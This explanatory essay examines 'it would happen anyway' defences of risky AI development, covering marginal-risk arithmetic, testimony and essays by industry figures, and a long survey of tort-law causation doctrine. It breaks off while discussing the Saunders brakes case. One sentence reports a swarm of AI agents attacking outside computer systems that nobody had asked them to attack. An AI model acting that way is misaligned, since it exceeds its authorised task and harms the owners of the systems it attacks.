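# How to assess "it would happen anyway" arguments in AI safety strategy

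## What the argument claims and who makes it

Companies and governments that take a risky step with artificial intelligence often defend it by saying that someone else would have taken it if they had not. They say this about training more powerful models, releasing them, and selling chips to other countries. The defence depends on an inevitability claim, which is a claim that the same outcome, or a worse one, would happen without the actor's step. Such claims are sometimes true, but they are easy to make because nobody can observe what would happen without the step, and the people who make them usually gain if others believe them.

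Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Its testers report that criminals could use the model to break into hospitals and banks, and they advise against releasing it. The chief executive releases it anyway, arguing that a rival is training a similar model, so the break-ins will happen whatever the company does.

### Three versions of the claim

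The executive's claim that "it would happen anyway" could mean three things. In the full-replacement version, the rival's model would lead to the same break-ins at about the same time, so holding back changes nothing. In the delay version, the break-ins would come later. In the comparison version, the rival takes less care, and its model would do more damage than the company's. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

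These claims need different evidence. For full replacement, the executive has to show that the rival's model is nearly finished, that it is about as dangerous, and that the rival intends to release it even if the company holds back. People tend to skip the last condition, but rivals watch each other, and a company that withholds a model on safety grounds may make its competitor more cautious or give it a reason to hurry.

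Someone who argues that a development would happen anyway, "only later", has to estimate the replacement lag, which is the time between one actor taking or refusing a step and another actor taking an equivalent one. They then have to say what that time would be worth. For example, three months might be long enough for hospitals to patch the security holes that the model can find, or the hospitals might not use the time.

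The comparison version needs evidence of how both companies behave and of whether the company's release would keep the rival's model out of use. If the rival releases its model anyway, criminals can pick whichever model has weaker safeguards, and the company's release has only given them another option.

This reasoning relies on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened, or would happen, if the actor had not taken the step. Marginal risk, the risk an actor adds to what others would cause in any case, depends on which counterfactual one accepts. Suppose releasing the company's model leads to ten break-ins a month, or 240 over two years. If the rival would release an equally dangerous model on the same day, withholding also leads to 240, so the marginal risk is zero. If the rival needs three months, withholding leads to 210, so the release adds 30. If the rival needs three months but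 its model leads to twelve break-ins a month, withholding leads to 252, so the company prevents twelve by going first, assuming its release keeps the rival's model out of use.

More generally, over a period of T months with a lag of L months, withholding does more harm than releasing only if the rival's model is more than T/(T − L) times as bad. Over two years, the rival's model would have to be more than about 14 percent worse if the lag is three months, and more than twice as bad if the lag is twelve months. So anyone who argues that someone worse would do it also has to say how soon.

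The choice of period matters too, because a three-month lag is an eighth of two years but almost nothing over a century. The word *eventually* is persuasive because it allows a period long enough to make the lag look negligible. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that superintelligent AI is bound to arrive, compares this reasoning to that of a person who concludes that, since they will die someday, it might as well be today. The essay proposes adding a number of years, as in "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable", which at least makes the claim a forecast that someone can check. It also doubts the forecast itself, because very few companies can advance the most capable models and each advance costs them enormous sums. That concentration makes it less likely that a newcomer would fill a gap, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival which already has the money, the staff and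 a half-trained model would not.

Nobody can settle a counterfactual with certainty, so much depends on two rules that aren't specific to AI. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear. If the rival's plans are secret, the executive's claim fails when the executive bears the burden and succeeds when the testers do. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. Most civil lawsuits require a claim to be more likely than not, while criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A 60 percent chance that the rival would have released its model meets the civil standard but falls well short of the criminal one. It also leaves a 40 percent chance that the company caused every one of the break-ins. Public arguments about AI rarely fix either rule in advance.

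### The argument in use

One of the best-known statements of the claim is an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. The email surfaced in public records, and Internal Tech Emails reproduced it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", staffed by many of the top fifty or so people in the field, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI that December.

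Within two sentences of the email, Altman moves from claiming that humanity will develop AI eventually to claiming that it matters who develops it first. The second claim is a comparison, but he doesn't say what Google would do worse or how long Google would take. A founder who starts a laboratory because others will build the technology anyway also adds one more builder, which the next founder can cite as a reason to do the same.

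By 2023, industry witnesses were making the claim in Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses often expressed the beliefs that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values. Senators took up all three beliefs.

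William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, argued most directly that AI was inevitable. He told the senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", because AI algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in an earlier hearing. Altman's testimony was less direct. He contrasted giving society time to come to grips with the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it omits the option of not building the system, but acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush without rules.

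These remarks make different claims. Dally was talking about software that already existed, and nobody can recall a published algorithm. But people may still be able to slow the training of the next model, which takes a great many chips of the kind Nvidia sells. Blumenthal was predicting what governments and companies would do, and he had a hand in deciding it. If enough legislators expect no rule, they will not write one, and the prediction will come true without being much evidence about the technology.

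The study is better evidence that the claim circulated than of how much it influenced anyone. Leach picked representative quotations and did not publish a count of how often each theme occurred, and a senator who echoes a witness may already have held the view. Leach also writes as a critic of the industry, as the title makes clear, but that doesn't change what the quoted people said.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the argument at greater length than any other head of a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. If one company declined to build it, others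 would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

By September he was asking for more than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both are reasons to think AI more dangerous, but they don't directly show that rivals had become more willing to stop. Shared alarm can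 make rivals more willing, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported within days that Altman and Musk had responded favorably, though such a response doesn't commit a company to slowing down.

In the September essay, Amodei also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, "it would only happen later" is a poor defence of going fast, since later would be safer.

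*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were taking care to prevent, and could come to dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. On this view, American companies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This is the comparison version of the argument, in which the replacement lag limits how much they can slow down. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be, and whether it would outlast the next model release, and the limit on slowing down is undefined until someone answers these questions.

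In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same paragraph he said that the field needed to slow down, which is compatible with rejecting a stop or pause. Only one of his three reasons against a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, depends on what others would do. The other two, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, would count against a pause even if every rival agreed to one. Showing that a pause was feasible would therefore leave his claim that it is undesirable unanswered.

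The same essay makes an unusually clear claim about marginal risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders believed the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist, chiefly because competitors would copy its safety practices. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". The company's net effect is therefore the reduction in risk minus the risk added by acceleration. He offers some evidence for the reduction, reporting that companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it drew them to Anthropic. He gives no comparable account of the added risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety, and that this is a bad trade if the safety is inadequate.

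Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes the verdict on pausing. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. He shares some of Amodei's worry about who would be first, but would find out China's answer by asking. He also estimates how much time a delay would gain, which claims about delay require but most people who make them never do. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three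 and a half to five months. They estimate that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain two or three days. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

### What can be said for it, and against it

People keep making the argument because it is partly right. Restraint that prevents no harm has drawbacks and no benefit. In the full-replacement case, the company that withholds its model loses revenue, its customers lose whatever good the model would have done them, and the hospitals suffer the same break-ins. The company may also lose staff and influence to a competitor that cares less. Anyone who still thinks the company should hold back needs another reason, such as the respectable view that one should not take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway.

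The simplest objection is that everyone can make this argument at once. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, explained in a blog post why he kept doing work that he expected to end his career. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also thought it would be disastrous for Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu gives Anthropic's work as a reason to continue his own, just as Amodei does with China's.

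Both may be right about what would follow if they alone stopped. But evidence about what happens if one developer refuses does not settle what happens if all of them refuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by pressing on, but all of them end up worse off than if they had held back together. Rules can change these incentives. Because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, Karpf denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. This is an inadequate answer to a single company facing a single decision, because the company has to take the rules as they are. It is a much better answer to a government, which can change them.

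Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in an essay quoted by Nick R.J. that people mostly invoke inevitability to justify what they have already decided to do for money or power. That is no doubt often true, but a self-serving claim can still be correct, so suspicion about motives is only a reason to ask for better evidence.

Courts and competition regulators have long had to judge claims of this kind. Some defendants argue that the harm would have happened without them, and some merging firms argue that the company being bought was about to close anyway. Courts and regulators must decide these cases on the available evidence, so they have had to settle who must prove what, and how convincingly.

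## Tort law on harm that would have happened anyway

To get compensation under tort law, an injured person (the plaintiff) normally has to prove that the defendant acted wrongfully, most often by being careless, and that this conduct caused the injury. A defendant who argues that the injury would have happened anyway may mean "I didn't cause it" or "I caused it but owe nothing". Judges have often failed to distinguish these two claims, which has caused much of the confusion in the case law.

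### The but-for test

Courts begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. As Robertson (2009) describes it, the plaintiff specifies an injury and the wrongful conduct, and the court decides whether the conduct was necessary for the injury. The plaintiff has to show that the conduct was more likely than not necessary.

In most cases, a court need only ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. CALI's *Negligence*, an open casebook, includes the case of Gary Garrison, who backed his pickup to the edge of a concrete slab at a county dump, threw his rubbish into a trailer below, and fell over the 14.5-foot drop as he climbed out of the truck. He and his wife sued the county, partly because it had put up no warning signs. But both had testified that they knew about the drop and had discussed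 being careful, so they would have learned nothing new from a sign. In 2002 the Oregon Supreme Court agreed that the missing sign had not caused the fall. The county had in effect argued that the fall would have happened anyway, and the plaintiffs' own testimony proved it.

The but-for test fails when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that at least two causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose two railways carelessly start fires on either side of a farm. The fires merge and burn down the farmhouse, which either fire would have burned down alone. The house would still have burned without the first railway's fire, so under the test the first railway did not cause the loss. The same reasoning applies to the second railway, so under the test neither railway caused the loss, even though their fires burned down the house.

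That result also gives the railways little reason to be careful. Suppose the house is worth $10,000 and each railway could prevent its fire by spending $1,000 on spark guards. If the second railway has no guards, the first gains nothing by fitting them, because it can escape liability by pointing to the second railway's fire. The second can reason the same way, and then neither spends the money. If a court instead makes two careless railways split the loss, each would owe $5,000, which is more than the $1,000 that guards cost, so both fit them.

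### Two fires in Minnesota and Wisconsin

American law students study this problem through *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota Supreme Court case. According to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, Jacob Anderson alleged that sparks from a locomotive started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918. He alleged that it smouldered until October 12, then flared up and burned his property shortly before the arrival of one of the great fires that swept northeastern Minnesota that day. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin, and according to H2O's *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Maire Railway Company*, it was unclear at trial whether the railway's fire, the others or some combination had done the damage.

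Anderson won. He had to show only that the railway's fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage, not that his property would have survived without it. The railway was liable even though a long drought and an extraordinary wind had spread the flames, according to a note on the case by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes.

Teachers usually present *Anderson* as a case of two fires that were each enough to destroy the property. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, points out that nobody proved this. Anderson had even offered evidence from which the jury could have found that the railway's own engines started the other fires. The judges said they were "not prepared to adopt the doctrine" that a railway escapes liability when nobody is responsible for the other fire. But they did not distinguish a fire proved to be natural from an unexplained one, and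 the railway had not proved that the other fire was natural.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (Justice Owen, 1927), a fire from the northeast and a fire from the northwest met 940 feet north of Kingston's property and burned it together. Either fire would have burned it alone. The jury attributed both fires to the railway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found good evidence that a locomotive had set the northeast fire, but no evidence connecting the railway to the northwest one.

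The railway could cite *Cook* (1898), in which the same court had excused a railway on very similar facts because nobody had traced the other fire to a responsible person. Owen declined to apply it. He wrote that excusing the railway merely because someone unknown had set the northwest fire would make a wrongdoer "a favorite of the law" at the expense of an innocent victim. If each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability. The court held the railway liable for all the damage.

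Owen treated natural fires differently. He was not inclined to criticise the rule that excuses a wrongdoer whose fire unites with one started by lightning, and he thought a raging forest fire might also excuse a railway if it swallowed up the railway's much smaller fire. But the railway had to prove that it had such an excuse, and it had not tried. The northwest fire was small, had been burning for about a day and showed no sign of a natural origin, so Owen was "morally certain" that some person had set it. His remarks about lightning therefore did not affect the outcome in *Kingston*, though later writers have relied on them heavily.

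### From "substantial factor" to the NESS test

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. The first two Restatements of Torts adopted the term "substantial factor", which helped plaintiffs like Anderson but gave juries little guidance, because nobody had defined how much counts as substantial. The drafters also used it to cover both causation and reasons for limiting liability. The third Restatement dropped the term in 2010. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement's reasoning persuaded the highest court of Massachusetts to return to the but-for test in most cases, including most of those with several alleged causes.

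Section 26 of the third Restatement sets out the but-for test, and section 27 adds an exception for overdetermined harm. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time had the others not occurred, each counts as a factual cause. Both railways in the farmhouse example therefore count as causes of the fire damage.

This exception gives the right answer without explaining why it is right. Wright tried to explain why with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which he developed from earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

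Applying it to the merged fires starts with the conditions that existed: the first railway's fire, the second railway's fire, oxygen, dry grass along both routes, no heavy rain, and a house still standing when the flames arrived. A smaller set of these conditions, with the first railway's fire but not the second's, was enough to burn the house down. Without the first railway's fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough. The first railway's fire was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause. The same reasoning makes the second railway's fire a cause. The fires are duplicative causes, which means that each was sufficient and they took effect together.

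Suppose instead that the first railway's fire reaches the house at noon and destroys it before the second railway's fire arrives at one o'clock. The set containing the noon fire is complete, as before. Any set built around the later fire is incomplete, because it requires a house still standing when that fire arrives. The noon fire is a preemptive cause, one that produces the harm before something else that would have been sufficient can take effect, and the later fire is not a cause at all.

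Under the but-for test, the first railway again did not cause the loss, since the house would have been gone by the afternoon without its fire. A lawyer could avoid this result by defining the harm as the loss of the house *at noon*. But then anything that changed the time of the loss by a minute would also count as a cause, including a neighbour who slowed the fire with a bucket of water.

The NESS test also covers harm from many contributions that were each too small to matter alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York case, 26 mill owners had each put sewage and other waste into a creek above the plaintiff's land. Each discharge was trivial, but together they made the land useless. Suppose it took twenty discharges to do this. Any one mill's discharge and nineteen others would then form a sufficient set, but the nineteen alone would not be sufficient. Each mill was therefore a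 cause, though none was necessary or sufficient on its own. The court reached the same conclusion without the test: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

### Objections to the NESS test

One objection to the NESS test is that the word "necessary" brings back the but-for test. Wright replies that under the but-for test, a court has to imagine a world without the defendant's act and predict what would have happened, whereas under the NESS test, it lists things that really happened and checks whether they would still be sufficient for the harm without one of them. A court could find that the railway's fire helped to burn Kingston's property without guessing how the other fire would have spread if no trains had run that day. This is an advantage, although the court still has to know what it takes for a fire to burn down a house.

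That last requirement leads to a more serious objection, that the test may be circular. If calling a set of conditions "sufficient" only means that they guarantee the result, the test counts some things as causes that plainly aren't. The third Restatement gives the example of someone who carelessly drives over a dead body. Being run over is, with the usual background conditions, enough to account for a body not being alive, so the driver would seem to have caused the death. Wright answers that the conditions for killing someone with a car include the victim's being alive at the time, just as the conditions for burning down a house include a house. A sceptic can reply that Wright knows to include that condition only because he already knows how cars kill people, so the test presupposes the idea of causation it was supposed to explain.

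Much of this is compatible with Wright's account. He holds that people learn causal laws through observation and experiment, and that the NESS test is a way of matching those laws to a particular event. That is usually enough for a court, because nobody in a fire case disputes that flames cannot destroy a house that has already burned down. But the test doesn't help when the relevant causal laws are unknown. In *Thomsen v. Rexall* (1965), a Californian patient blamed her inflamed blood vessels on drugs that a pharmacy had supplied by mistake, and the defendants blamed the cortisone she was already taking. Medical science had not established what caused the inflammation, so nobody could list the conditions needed to apply the test.

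Another objection is that the test counts too many things as causes. Suppose someone throws a lit match into a forest fire that then destroys a town. One can describe the forest fire as "at least big enough to destroy the town with the help of one more match", which makes the match a necessary element of a sufficient set. This looks like a verbal trick, but Wright denies that it is one, because a fire big enough to destroy ten towns is at least big enough to destroy one, and because the same reasoning makes each of the 26 mills a cause. He accepts that the match is a cause and would excuse the person who threw it on the separate ground that the contribution was trivial. His position is consistent, but it makes "cause" so broad that calling something a cause settles very little about who should pay.

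Courts do not consistently agree with Wright about small causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they always hold the person behind the big cause liable, but sometimes excuse people whose contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. They are also more lenient towards failures to act. Suppose a garage forgets to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then hits a pedestrian without ever touching the pedal. Repairing the brakes would not have prevented the accident, because the driver did not use them, and pressing the pedal would not have prevented it either, because the brakes did not work. Most courts hold neither party liable in such cases. Wright thinks this is a mistake, and suspects that judges overlook passive causes because people cannot see them at work as they can see a fire.

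### Causing a death and owing nothing for it

Even a defendant who plainly caused an injury may owe little or nothing, because damages are meant to compensate for what the plaintiff lost, and that depends on what the plaintiff would otherwise have had. Dillof (2014), in *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires*, gives the example of a teacher who dies in a taxi because the driver was careless. The driver caused the death, but if the teacher already had an incurable cancer that would have ended his career in six months, the driver owes six months of lost wages rather than a full career's.

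The best-known case is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932). Boys in the town of Berlin had for years climbed the girders of a public bridge and sat close to the electricity company's wires, and the company knew they climbed there. A boy of fourteen leaned out from a girder about nineteen feet above the bridge floor, lost his balance, and grabbed a wire to save himself. The wires normally carried no current in the daytime, but this one did, and the shock killed him.

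The company had caused the boy's death, since the current killed him before he could fall. But the court held that the company would owe no damages for the death if the fall would have killed him anyway. If he would have survived the fall with severe injuries, the company would owe only the value of his life in that injured state. The first jury had failed to agree, and the Supreme Court left these questions for a later one. They were hard to answer because the boys sometimes dived into the river from those same girders.

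Two English decisions deal with cases where the other cause came later. In *Baker v. Willoughby* (1969), a driver injured a man's leg. Before the trial, a thief shot the man in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the driver liable for the original disability even after the amputation. In *Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer's negligence left a worker with a bad back, and an unrelated spinal disease later disabled him completely. The Lords held the employer liable only until the time the disease would have disabled him anyway.

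If each man's first injury would have cost him £1,000 a year for ten years, and the second event came after three, the driver in *Baker* would owe £10,000 and the employer in *Jobling* £3,000, although in both cases something else would have disabled the man after the third year. The difference makes sense given what each man could recover from someone else. A thief who shoots a leg that is already bad owes only for making it worse. If the driver stopped paying on the day of the shooting, nobody would pay for the original disability, and the man would be worse off than if only the driver had wronged him. The man with the bad back had nobody else to claim from either, but that was because nobody had wronged him by giving him a disease. In *Jobling*, the Lords criticised some of the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overturn its result.

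### The no-worse-off limitation

Wright finds a rule behind these decisions that he calls the no-worse-off limitation. Someone who has wrongfully caused a harm does not have to pay for it if the harm would almost certainly have occurred anyway *in the absence of wrongful conduct by anyone*. The rule therefore compares what happened with a world in which everybody behaved properly, rather than one in which the defendant behaved properly and everything else stayed the same.

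If only the railway had behaved properly, the northwest fire would still have burned Kingston's property. If nobody had acted wrongfully, there would have been neither fire, assuming that whoever set the northwest one did so wrongfully, and the property would have survived. So the railway has to pay. If lightning had started the northwest fire, the property would have burned even without any wrongful conduct, and the railway would owe nothing. The same comparison leaves out the thief in *Baker*, because he acted wrongfully, but includes the disease in *Jobling*. As Wright puts it, "You cannot sue yourself," so the comparison also includes the boy's own carelessness in *Dillon*.

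Wright defends this choice of comparison by arguing that tort law exists to protect people from injuries that others wrongfully inflict. Kingston was entitled to have every neighbour refrain from carelessly burning his property, and the fact that two of them failed does not excuse either of them. A defendant is therefore not helped by showing that another wrongdoer was ready to do the same damage, and an AI company that pointed to a reckless rival would be in the same position as the railway.

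It makes no difference if the other wrongdoer cannot be sued. Rose Cipollone smoked cigarettes made by Liggett from 1942 to 1968 and died of cancer in 1984. Federal law barred any claim that cigarette makers had failed to warn smokers after 1965. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Liggett could not escape responsibility for the years before 1966 by arguing that its conduct after 1965 might have been enough to cause the cancer. Wright agrees, because the federal law protected Liggett from being sued over the later conduct but did not make that conduct right.

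Wright also requires the defendant to prove that the harm was nearly certain to happen anyway. Showing that it probably would have happened is not enough, because the defendant has already done something wrong and caused a loss by it.

The plaintiff must also have faced the *same* loss. Wright imagines a badly built dam that bursts in an ordinary storm. The flood sweeps away a house and puts out a fire, started by lightning, that was about to burn it down. If the owner had no insurance, the flood has left them no worse off, so the dam's builder owes nothing. But if they were insured against fire and not flood, insurance would have covered the loss from the fire, so the builder has to pay. English judges had faced the same problem by 1506. A man moved a parson's corn from a field into a barn to save it from straying cattle, and the corn perished there. He had to pay, because the cattle's owner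 would have been liable for anything they ate, while nobody else was liable for the loss in the barn.

An injury is still a harm even if it happens to save the plaintiff from something worse. Suppose a careless driver breaks a traveller's leg, and the traveller misses a flight that crashes. The accident saved the traveller's life, but the traveller would not otherwise have suffered a broken leg, and Wright would make the driver pay for it. Lost wages are a harder case. In Dillof's example, a taxi driver permanently disables a teacher on the way to a cruise ship, which then sinks with everyone aboard. Scholars disagree about whether the driver owes a lifetime of earnings to someone who would otherwise have drowned. Dillof would reduce the award wherever the plaintiff would have suffered the identical harm without the accident, though he describes this as a minority view.

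The limitation concerns compensation after the event and does not make wrongful conduct acceptable. Wright notes that a person who learns in time that someone is about to injure them wrongfully can seek a court order to stop it. He also thinks the limitation would rarely apply in criminal law, which treats a crime as a wrong against society as well as an injury to one person.

### When the other cause is innocent

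Whether the limitation applies to merged fires is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts almost always hold a wrongdoer liable when the other sufficient cause is a natural event such as an avalanche. The second Restatement also supports liability. In one of its illustrations, a company's negligent fire merges with a fire that lightning started, and a jury may still hold the company responsible.

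Wright examined the seven cases that the third Restatement cites for this view and found that only one court had clearly endorsed it, in a remark that did not affect the outcome. *Kyriss v. State* (1985), from Montana, is typical of the rest. A prisoner with diseased arteries lost part of his leg after prison staff neglected an infected toe, and the state blamed the arteries. But his surgeon found that recent clots, not the old disease, had blocked the blood flow. Nobody proved that he would have lost the leg anyway, so the state's defeat does not show what happens when a defendant does prove it.

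On the other side, Wright can cite cases that defendants won. In *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), an Ohio city had neglected the drains in an embankment, but the most extraordinary storm in the state's history would have flooded the plaintiff's land even if the drains had been clear. In a 1976 New Jersey case, a nuclear power station killed fish when the water it discharged suddenly became colder. Its operator escaped liability because the river water would have been just as cold and would have killed them anyway. David Fischer, a law professor whose work the drafters had relied on, changed his mind after studying cases like *Jobling* and came to support the limitation. Wright has the stronger argument about these particular cases. But he is arguing for a rule he favours, and the judges in most of the cases confused causation with liability so thoroughly that their decisions can be read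 in more than one way.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) discusses this question for care facilities that carelessly expose a resident to COVID-19. If another resident also exposed that person to the virus, but did so without acting unreasonably because of a disability, the facility could escape liability under a rule like Wright's by pointing to that exposure. Infectious diseases very often have an innocent source of this kind.

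Section 27 of the third Restatement makes the wrongdoer a factual cause whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent, but leaves open how much the wrongdoer owes. The drafters took up that question in section 12 of a later part of the Restatement, on remedies. Sebok's 2023 law school symposium talk, *Damages*, sets out the four rules in a 2022 draft of that section.

| | The two causes take effect together | The other cause comes later, before the trial |
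|---|---|---|
| **The other cause is wrongful** | Both wrongdoers are liable, and the court may divide the damages between them | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss |
| **The other cause is innocent** | The draft takes no position | The wrongdoer pays only for losses up to the time of the innocent event |

The right-hand column matches *Baker* and *Jobling*. The gap in the table is the lightning fire. Sebok explains that the drafters saw two principles conflict in that case. One is that wrongdoers should repair all the natural consequences of what they did, which is why both railways pay when both are careless. The other is that no wrongdoer should have to pay for what nature would inevitably have done, which is why the employer in *Jobling* could stop paying. The drafters could not find a reason to prefer either principle when the wrongful and the innocent cause strike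 at the same moment.

Sebok also has doubts about the rule for later innocent events. He thinks it looks easy because in most of the cases the plaintiff died of something else before the trial and would have earned nothing after that anyway. In one of his examples, someone carelessly blinds a pilot, and a year later, just before the trial, she catches a disease that would have destroyed her sight. Under the draft she gets one year's lost pay, on the ground that the airline would have dismissed her after the disease. But the airline never did so, and under the same draft, courts should not cut off real losses because of hypothetical events. In his last example, someone's negligence makes a woman infertile, and a year later she catches a disease that would have done the same. The defendant would owe her for only one year of a lifelong disappointment. Sebok finds this very hard to accept, though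 he admits that he has no airtight argument against it.

Sebok also objects to the rule for later wrongful events. A basketball player has a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends his career on the first day of the contract, and a year later a careless doctor does something that would have ended it anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million. If the second event had been a disease, the cyclist would have owed $1 million, and Sebok cannot see why the cyclist should pay more because the second event was somebody's fault. Wright's comparison gives a reason, which is that the player would have earned the full $5 million if everyone had behaved properly. Under the draft, the doctor owes nothing for the lost salary because the player's career was already over. If the cyclist owed only the first year's salary, the player would be $4 million short because two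 people had wronged him instead of one.

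## How courts test the claim that someone else would have acted

All of these rules depend on what would have happened otherwise, and in a lawsuit one side has to prove it. In American tort law, the plaintiff first has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If the defendant then argues that the harm would have happened anyway, the defendant often has to prove that, and to a higher standard.

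### Who has to prove what

When someone breaks a leg in a car crash, the cause is easy to prove because nothing else is likely to have broken it. Diseases are harder, since many have several possible causes. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces the drafters' explanation of how courts use statistics in such cases. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people get a certain cancer, but 18 in every 100,000 people who have worked with a certain solvent get it. Ten of those 18 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that the solvent caused a particular worker's cancer is 8 in 18, or 44 percent, which is too low for the worker to win.

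But suppose smoking accounts for six of the ten ordinary cases, and this worker never smoked. If the two causes work independently, that leaves eight cases from the solvent and four from everything else. The chance that the solvent caused this worker's case rises to 67 percent, and the worker can win. So the drafters advise courts not to require that exposure at least double the risk. They also warn that ruling out the known causes helps little when most of the causes are unknown.

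Even after the plaintiff proves causation, the no-worse-off limitation may excuse the defendant. Wright observes that courts often treat it as a defense that the defendant must raise and prove. The *Kingston* court put this burden on the railway, and the Ohio Supreme Court put it on the city whose drains failed in a record storm. In *Maurer v. United States* (1981), a federal appeals court applied the same rule to people who were already ill when the defendant injured them. The defendant can have the damages reduced by whatever the illness would inevitably have caused, but must prove how much that is. Wright takes his standard of near certainty from David Robertson's formula, which requires the other danger to have been "so far advanced and so nearly certain" that ignoring it would seem dishonest.

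Thin evidence therefore counts against the defendant at this stage, even when the other cause was extraordinary. In an 1878 English case, a dock company had built a retaining bank a few inches too low, and an extraordinary tide flooded its neighbour's land. The trial judge found too little evidence that the tide would have done the same damage, or any damage, if the bank had been the right height. In Wisconsin, an extraordinary storm blew an unsound tree onto a railway line and derailed a train, but nobody showed that the storm would have blown down a sound one.

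The same question comes up outside accident cases. Strassfeld (1992), in *If*, gives the example of an employer who insists that it would have fired a bus driver for leaving his keys in the bus and taking unauthorised breaks, even if he had not been recruiting his colleagues to a union. In the case behind that example, the US Supreme Court let the labour board put the burden of proof on the employer. Strassfeld finds that judges tend to answer such questions with either "bravado" or "dread", and that shifting the burden is one way to avoid answering them. The dread is understandable when the answer depends on what people would have chosen. Saying how many pupils of each race would have attended a school if officials had never broken the law is much harder than saying that a building would still be standing if nobody had blown it up. One scholar compared answering the school question to "writing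 a treatise on the habits of unicorns".

### What *Saunders* decided

The example of the unrepaired brakes that the driver never used comes from *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case. The injured person blamed a car rental company for failing to maintain the brakes. Scholars usually say that the brakes were defective but the company was not liable because the accident would have happened anyway.

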